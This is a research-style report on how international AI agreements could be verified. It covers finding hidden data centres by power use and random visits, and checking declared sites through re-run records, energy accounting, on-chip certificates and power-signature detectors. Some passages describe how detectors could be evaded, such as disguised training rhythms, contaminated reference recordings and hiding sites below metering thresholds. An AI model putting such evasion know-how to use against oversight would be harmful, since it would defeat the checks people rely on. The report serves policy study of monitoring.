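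All of this applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were actively concealing a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, outsiders could not fully rule out its existence, though they think the larger site would be difficult to hide. Syria's reactor is a reason to take this seriously, because American analysts had seen the building on satellite images two years before they learned it was a reactor.

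### What the power company can see

The two recent studies disagree about whether electricity use would reveal a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among those of the millions of American businesses that run refrigerators, telephone equipment or other machinery day and night. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, thinks that utilities could pick out a site using 26 kilowatts if it had its own meter.

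Parshall has the better evidence. A US government survey suggests that only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, so there cannot be millions averaging 100. Few of these larger buildings use power as steadily as a computer training an AI model. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand. A typical business is busy by day and closed at night, so its load factor is about 0.5. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

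The number of sites inspectors would have to visit is less certain. If the same proportion held for all 492,000 or so American buildings of that size, about 3,700 would look suspicious, but a computer model of the national building stock implies only about eight. The metered buildings were mostly on campuses and may not be typical. Even 3,700 sites would be a manageable number to visit.

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at as many as 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, installed smart meters and later began a material balance for electricity, comparing the amount entering each local line with what customers' meters recorded. Theft fell by more than 80 per cent, but it had been falling since 2012 and the line-by-line comparison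 began only in late 2014, so the meters account for most of the drop. The comparison would miss a site that paid its bills, because it reveals only stolen electricity.

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining, which also keeps large numbers of chips running around the clock, is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021 the Chinese government ordered officials to look for mining in records of abnormal electricity use. University of Cambridge data showed China's share of world Bitcoin mining falling to almost nothing that August, but in September it was back at 22 per cent, which the Cambridge researchers took as a sign of significant underground mining. China had a strong central government with access to grid data, but its officials either could not find many of the miners or, in some cases, did not try very hard.

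More sensitive methods bring more false alarms. Parshall tested a detector that looks for the regular pulse in a training run's power use. He added the recorded power use of real training jobs to recordings from the electricity networks of two American research campuses. In some conditions the detector found a 16-chip site in every hour tested, but its alarm level was set to allow about one false alarm a day on each line. The United States has roughly 200,000 local lines, so a national system with that setting would raise about 6 million false alarms a month.

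### Random visits

A small site is harder to find when it is inside a larger business and shares its meter. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice the site if it used more than a fifth of the metered electricity. About 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity for a 16-chip site to stay below that level. Inspectors could not check all of them quickly, but they might not need to.

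A training run normally takes place in one data centre because its chips exchange results constantly. With newer methods, separate groups of chips can each train a copy of the model and exchange results only occasionally. A developer could therefore spread one run over many small sites. Each site would be harder to detect, but inspectors would have more chances to find one.

Suppose that *k* of *N* possible places contain hidden chips and that inspectors visit *n* of the *N* at random. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all of them escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of finding at least one is:

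P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall calculates that 131 sites with 16 chips each could complete a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations in two years. If inspectors make 5,300 visits in that time, they see only 2.3 per cent of the 235,000 places, but they will probably find something:

P = 1 − (1 − 5,300 ÷ 235,000)^131 = 95 per cent

That is about 2,650 visits a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 30,000 that the US agency for workplace safety makes.

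The result depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run, because a smaller run needs fewer sites.

| Training run, in operations | Hidden 16-chip sites | Chance of finding one in 5,300 visits | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 26% | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 95% | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | Over 99.9% | 267 |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a firm limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Parshall found the 16-chip threshold in the same draft. By the same calculation, two small sites could pass 10^24 operations within two years, and inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding either. Random visits are therefore a reasonable way to enforce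 the looser limits but impractical for the strictest one.

Larger sites could be hidden in fewer places. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American businesses use enough power to hide a site with 2,048 chips. Only about fifty use enough to hide one with 20,000 chips. They are all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel, and inspectors could visit every one of these businesses.

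These figures depend on several generous assumptions. The formula assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If half of such visits failed, the chance of success in the main example would drop from 95 to 77 per cent, and getting back to 95 would take twice as many visits. Inspectors also have to know roughly how large the hidden sites are, or they would need about 6,750 visits a year. Parshall's test of a very simple screen, which flagged lasting increases in monthly electricity use, missed 17 to 26 per cent of the sites that the calculation assumes a utility would notice. Accounting for the missed sites would nearly double the number of visits. Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices, which contain the figures for failed visits and the test of the screen, but readers can check the arithmetic on failed visits.

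The calculation's most important assumption is that the national grid can be trusted. It covers a private company in a country whose government wants to catch it, and it leaves out sites that generate their own power. When the state itself is the suspect, the power company answers to it. Saddam Hussein's government, which buried Tarmiya's power lines, would have been very unlikely to hand over honest records of the plant's electricity use. An outside inspectorate would then need its own instruments on the grid and the right to choose where to put them.

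How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what the cheater stands to win or lose. Parshall borrows a rule from the theory of inspections, in which cheating is worthwhile only if:

P < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government thinks a secret AI system would be worth nineteen times the penalty for getting caught, only a detection rate above 95 per cent will deter it. Inspectors can achieve little alone, because if the penalty is close to zero, as it was for North Korea in 1993, almost no detection rate is high enough.

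### People who might talk

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Five would protect whistleblowers who report violations, four include interviews or other intelligence from human sources, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. These measures address a weakness of satellites and meters, which are worst at detecting small sites, but informants are also poor at exposing them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces in sales records and permits.

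Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, so one or two full-time people could maintain all 131 sites in the main example. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. Even counting them, the group could be much smaller than the 500 people in the earlier leak model, for which the best estimate of exposure was only 0.3 per cent.

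A witness at a computing site would need to understand much less than one at a weapons plant. Biopreparat's technicians could work for years without learning what their microbes were for, but an electrician who has wired a room for several thousand AI chips can report the room without knowing which model they are training. The electrician may not know whether the owner has declared it. Governments could solve that by publishing the list of declared sites, or by letting people check an address in confidence, though companies would probably object to publishing the locations of their most valuable buildings.

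Watching where researchers work is a more doubtful method. AI companies keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, so the fact that a researcher had stopped publishing would be as weak a clue as the gaps in Soviet scientific journals were. The monitoring would also intrude on many innocent people.

Interviews would be most useful early in an agreement, when inspectors were checking whether the first declarations were complete. Chip sellers, builders and former employees could help, and many of them would work outside the country under inspection and have less to fear from its government. Their evidence would need the same checks as Pasechnik's. If someone reported a secret data centre, inspectors could check the claimed address, size and power demand, and they should take any error seriously. American analysts failed to do this when a wall contradicted Curveball's account.

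### How much could stay hidden

Several groups have now estimated how much computing a state could hide, but their numbers measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| AI Futures Project | What China could secretly divert before an agreement | 0.1 to 1.4% of the world total |
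| Koopmanschap and Barten | A single hidden site that outsiders could not rule out | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Teague and colleagues | A single underwater site that a rich state could build | 100,000 |

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, made its estimate for Plan A, a scenario it published in 2026 in which the United States and China agree to limit AI. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well, and that the United States also enforces its policies well but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure. It comes to between 20,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents when applied to the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Plan A has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million.

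*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of the group's range, so it is a poor guide to the most likely amount.

Even the pessimistic end of the forecast may be too hopeful. On Epoch's central estimate, smugglers had taken about 3 per cent of the world's computing into China by the end of 2025, and on its lowest, at least 1.3 per cent. Not all of those chips would end up in a secret programme, but the forecast depends heavily on the United States enforcing its rules much better than it did in 2024 and 2025. The blog post also claims, too confidently, that finding all existing chips would be only slightly harder than controlling the supply of new ones. It relies on customer records to trace the chips outside giant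 data centres. Those records usually identify the first buyer, but the smuggling cases concern what happened to the chips after that sale.

The underwater study looks in detail at whether an undeclared site could be built underwater. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and a Chinese company runs small commercial sites off Hainan and Shanghai. The Shanghai site, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 65 times as much. Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and many such faults need somebody to handle the equipment.

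Inspectors have the best chance of finding an underwater computing site during its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle large power cables. Inspectors can use satellites to track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the site's steel hulls. Once the site was running, its heat would usually be indistinguishable from natural variation in the sea's temperature, and microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up its hum. Satellites might detect ships returning to the same place for repairs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is much more likely to use a site on land, so inspectors should spend most of their effort there.

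The amount of computing a hidden site could do matters as much as its size. On Parshall's figures, about 20,000 H100s could complete 10^27 operations, the highest of the proposed limits, in two years. A site with 100,000 H100s would take about five months. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right that outsiders could not rule out a site of that size, no current search method can guarantee that a determined state has kept to any of the limits.

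A secret programme with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would still be far behind everyone else if declared sites kept growing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks a country with that share would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. Governments would therefore have time to find the site, but less if the programme learned better methods from public research. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such improvements to keep lowering the amount of computing that inspectors need to find, so a search that was good enough when an agreement began could become inadequate even if nobody built another hidden site.

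## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

An inspectorate that had found every large data centre in a country would still not know what the chips inside were doing. The same chips can train a forbidden AI model or run a permitted one for customers (inference). Operators switch between the two by loading different software, which leaves the building, its power lines and its cooling towers looking the same. Biopreparat's reserve plants posed a similar problem, because staff could have switched a fermenter from lawful use to weapons production when ordered.

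The agreement would determine what inspectors look for. It might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests before a model goes into wide use, or restrict models built for military purposes. In each case, inspectors would need to know which programs had run on which data, and the host would have good reasons to withhold that information.

### Why some technologies are easier to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the success or failure of arms control partly by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are harder to tell apart. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. As use becomes wider, inspections will expose more unrelated secrets.

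They sorted 24 weapons technologies this way. The table shows four of them, and its last row applies the same scheme to AI data centres.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy | Low | Several treaties, the first of them checked without inspections |
| Warships | Easy | High | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
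| Nuclear fuel production | Hard | Low | Inspectors inside civilian plants |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | High | A ban without inspectors |
| AI data centres | Hard | High | No agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of "hard" and "high" a dead zone. Of the technologies they put there, which include drones and cyber weapons, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement. They expect AI to end up there too, and suggest that governments try to regulate how states use it, even though this means reacting after the damage is done.

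Their appendix also puts semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone, but only as a brief illustration. They left both out of the main analysis because neither is a weapon, and they note that governments have never seriously considered limiting them. The pessimistic forecast for AI is therefore an inference from other technologies.

A technology can also change category. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed largely because the same Soviet rockets launched both satellites and warheads. Washington wanted inspections to tell the two uses apart, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets used well-known launch sites, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. Military and civilian satellites, however, became harder to tell apart as satellites grew more capable and more widely used. For data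 centres, better monitoring could make forbidden work easier to recognise, and better protection of secrets could make inspections less risky for the host.

### Is computing like nuclear material?

The argument for treating it that way starts from the chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and only a few companies can make. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose an accounting system for all large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They reject a system based primarily on electricity because it has too many other uses.

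The comparison works less well once the chips are running. If somebody takes a kilogram of plutonium for a bomb, it is missing from the store, but a chip that has spent a month on forbidden training is still in its rack, and an inspector who counts the chips will find them all. Nobody can measure afterwards the month of computing time that was used. Training also leaves no residue on the walls for inspectors to sample.

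AI also has no lasting equivalent of a significant quantity, because a given ability needs less computing as methods improve. Baker and colleagues therefore think that no fixed limit on computing could work indefinitely. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that some models gain new abilities without further training by computing for longer when they answer a question.

A third difference is how long inspectors have to act. The IAEA plans its inspections around the days or months a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. A finished AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy at once, so inspectors who found a forbidden training run after it ended would usually be too late.

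Nuclear accounting is therefore a good model for tracking chips, but a poor one for checking what they are computing. An inspector at a running data centre is more like a bioweapons inspector looking at a fermenter than a nuclear inspector accounting for material.

### Declarations and re-run records

Baker and colleagues divide the task much as safeguards divide correctness from completeness. Inspectors must check that the operator's work took place as declared and met the rules. They must also check that the declared chips were not used for undeclared work. Iraqi scientists used a safeguarded reactor this way when they secretly made a few grams of plutonium in it.

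Operators would declare their models, training data, code and records of use, and keep intermediate results from each training run. Inspectors could then pick parts of a run at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and check whether the results roughly match the operator's.

Suppose an operator splits the record of a run into 1,000 parts, of which 20 are false, and inspectors repeat 100 of them. As with random visits to possible sites, the chance of finding at least one is about:

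1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

If only one part were false, the chance would be 10 per cent. Inspectors who use sampling are therefore much more likely to catch large lies than small ones, which is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale work. Researchers have published methods for re-running training records, but inspectors would also need better tests for fabricated records.

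A more basic limit is that re-running can't reveal a job the operator didn't declare. It can only show that declared work took place.

### Accounting for a site's total computing

To find omitted jobs, inspectors would need something like a material balance for computing time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared work used 6.3 million of them, and repairs and idle time took up another 0.7 million, 200,000 chip-hours would be unaccounted for, enough to run about 280 chips all month.

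The operator could misreport all these figures, so inspectors would want an independent measurement. Electricity is the obvious candidate because every calculation uses some. In simple terms:

energy measured = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overheads

An inspector's meter shows only total energy use. If the declared job could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, a reading of 100 might mean that the job used all 100, or that it used 80 and undeclared work used the other 20. The range is wide in practice because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings.

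In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this range on Nvidia A100 chips. They expressed the hidden work a meter could miss as a share of the most work the machine could have done in the declared type of arithmetic.

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they could not rule out |
|---|---|
| A perfect power meter only, worst case | 116% |
| A perfect power meter only, in a test on real chips | At least 41% |
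| The meter and every extra check considered | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It also combines the extremes of several measurements, and perhaps no real job reaches all of them at once. The extra checks include re-running the declared work under the conditions inspectors observed.

At a site with 100,000 chips, even the best result, 5.9 per cent, leaves room to hide the work of 5,900 chips. On Parshall's figures for H100s, that many could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight months. Inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants. A power meter is useful as a check on total computing only together with re-run records and other evidence.

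### Monitors inside and outside the chip

Chips could also sign a certificate saying which code and data produced a given AI model. This would rely on confidential computing, a feature some leading chips already have, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has already used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

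Security is the main weakness. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspectorate would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and neither the United States nor China would readily trust the other's manufacturers.

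Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing data centres. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. The host would worry that the devices might spy on it, and the inspectors would worry that the host might tamper with them. Both sides would therefore need to agree on a simple, open design and take apart some of the finished devices to check them.

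Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues think states could introduce them sooner than other checks. Inspectors should first interview the engineers who wrote the training code, because they know what the chips at a declared site are computing, whereas a technician who replaces faulty chips there may not.

| Check | What exists | What it still needs |
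|---|---|---|
| Declared work | Operators' own records | Agreed rules and a body to receive the declarations |
| Re-run records | Published methods for training | Computers that both sides trust; tests for invented records |
| Accounting for total computing | Power meters and early measurements | Better estimates of the energy that honest work needs |
| Features inside chips | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Much stronger security |
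| Taps and sensors | Laboratory experiments | Devices that both sides trust, tested at full scale |
| Staff reports | Long experience in other fields | Legal protection, and evidence of how well they work |

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install separate devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues set no date, and warn that operators will probably be able to evade the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. The more cautious view looks safer, because tests of the sensors have only recently begun. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so they are not fully independent.

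### Telling training from other work by its power use

Inspectors who cannot measure how much computing took place may still be able to tell what kind it was from the power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips serving customers don't share this rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times.

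Researchers first looked for such patterns on single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor to one chip's power cable and recorded 1,610 samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on types of model that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari reached about 98 per cent in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second. But the operator's hardware supplies those readings, and detection fell to 43 per cent for the best-disguised training.

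An inspectorate could hardly attach a fast sensor to every chip in a country. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore asked whether one slower meter on a rack or a whole building would be enough. They had no power recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated them. In half the simulations, a large training run used most of the computing capacity, and in the other half, inference did. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in all of them.

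The rhythm of a real training run drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. It found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A search for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 per cent once the rhythm drifted moderately.

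The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Monthly electricity records, which might help find an undeclared site, would be useless for this purpose.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

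They also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest. In a small experiment on a real chip, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing for the same result. The experiment trained a model with only 30 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so it is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

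The simulation is the study's greatest weakness. Its training half follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Real inference may be more regular than they assumed. For example, a company processing a large batch of documents overnight could produce a rhythm much like that of training.

The method also detects a rhythm but does not show how large the run is or whether the agreement allows it. It would work best at a site that had declared only inference. If an agreement permitted training below some limit, inspectors could use an alarm only to decide which records to ask for.

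The best measurements so far on real hardware come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program only on the declared work, so that it would flag anything different. The program found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

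One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. If the observed rate held for every chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the program raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because the program can miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording sessions and regularly test the monitor on known training runs, though these tests do not reveal every bad recording.

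### Access and secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses this episode to argue that checks on AI could fall into a vicious circle, in which a government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, and the other side, still in doubt, demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

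Daley does not test this idea, but the talks on a biological inspectorate followed a rather similar course. Data centres also hold more secrets than most factories. A company's training methods and models may be its most valuable property, and a thief could copy them. The same building may process intelligence or military plans. Even a monthly total could show a rival how quickly a country can assemble computing power for a large project.

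Managed access, as practised under existing treaties, helps only a little. A chemical company can cover a control panel while inspectors take a sample from a tank, but in a data centre, the code and data that the operator wants to hide are often what the inspectors came to check.

Scher and Thiergart offer a partial solution in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Operators would show that their chips' general activity matched an approved pattern, such as running a well-known model on 128 H100s. That activity probably looks much the same whether the model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore study the code while the model handled harmless questions, and stay away when it handled secret ones.

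Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious system in which inspectors never see the records at all:

1. While the operator's chips work, trusted hardware calculates a short code from the programs and data. The code works like a fingerprint. It does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The inspectors keep these codes.
3. Later, the operator sends the full records in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
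4. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the results come out.

Such a system would greatly reduce what inspectors learn, but both sides would have to trust the neutral data centre and the hardware that produces the codes. No such centre exists, and governments would have to agree on where to put it. The tests could also leak information if inspectors could keep asking questions. Daley therefore wants the host to be able to see exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley also warns that better AI may eventually extract more from stored data than anyone now expects, which is a good reason to delete the data early.

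### Who would do the inspecting

Three recent proposals draw on the older agencies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible versions for AI. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies are rated medium, and lists of all the hardware in each data centre are rated low because no central body has the power to demand them.

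These ratings mostly measure political difficulty. Counting hardware is technically one of the easiest checks, and it would contribute far more to an inspection than another collection of press reports. The database is worth building soon, but it would not count as verification.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, favour a new international organisation modelled on the chemical weapons agency, which has long experience with private industry. They studied 33 arms control treaties and found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties.

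Their organisation would rely first on continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would address the main reason no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Recruitment could be a serious problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They also point out that the chemical agency loses expertise because its staff must leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate would need to revise its methods far more often than the chemical agency, so such losses would harm it even more.

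Daley starts with only the United States and China. The two countries would announce large training runs in advance, and a joint technical office would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access if the two did not match. This would be quicker to negotiate than a global treaty, and it would require only warning, not limits on what either side may build. But the joint office would have no neutral majority to settle a dispute, and other countries that host large data centres would also have to cooperate.

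Any of these bodies would have to decide how strong a signal justifies a visit. If an agency ran Kimpson and colleagues' combined test afresh each day at 1,000 innocent sites, it could expect one or two false alarms a day. If it inspected after every alarm, it would send teams to innocent sites hundreds of times a year. It would be more sensible to request records first and visit only if they did not explain the alarm. The whole process would need a deadline of days, because a training run could finish while officials were still arguing about access.
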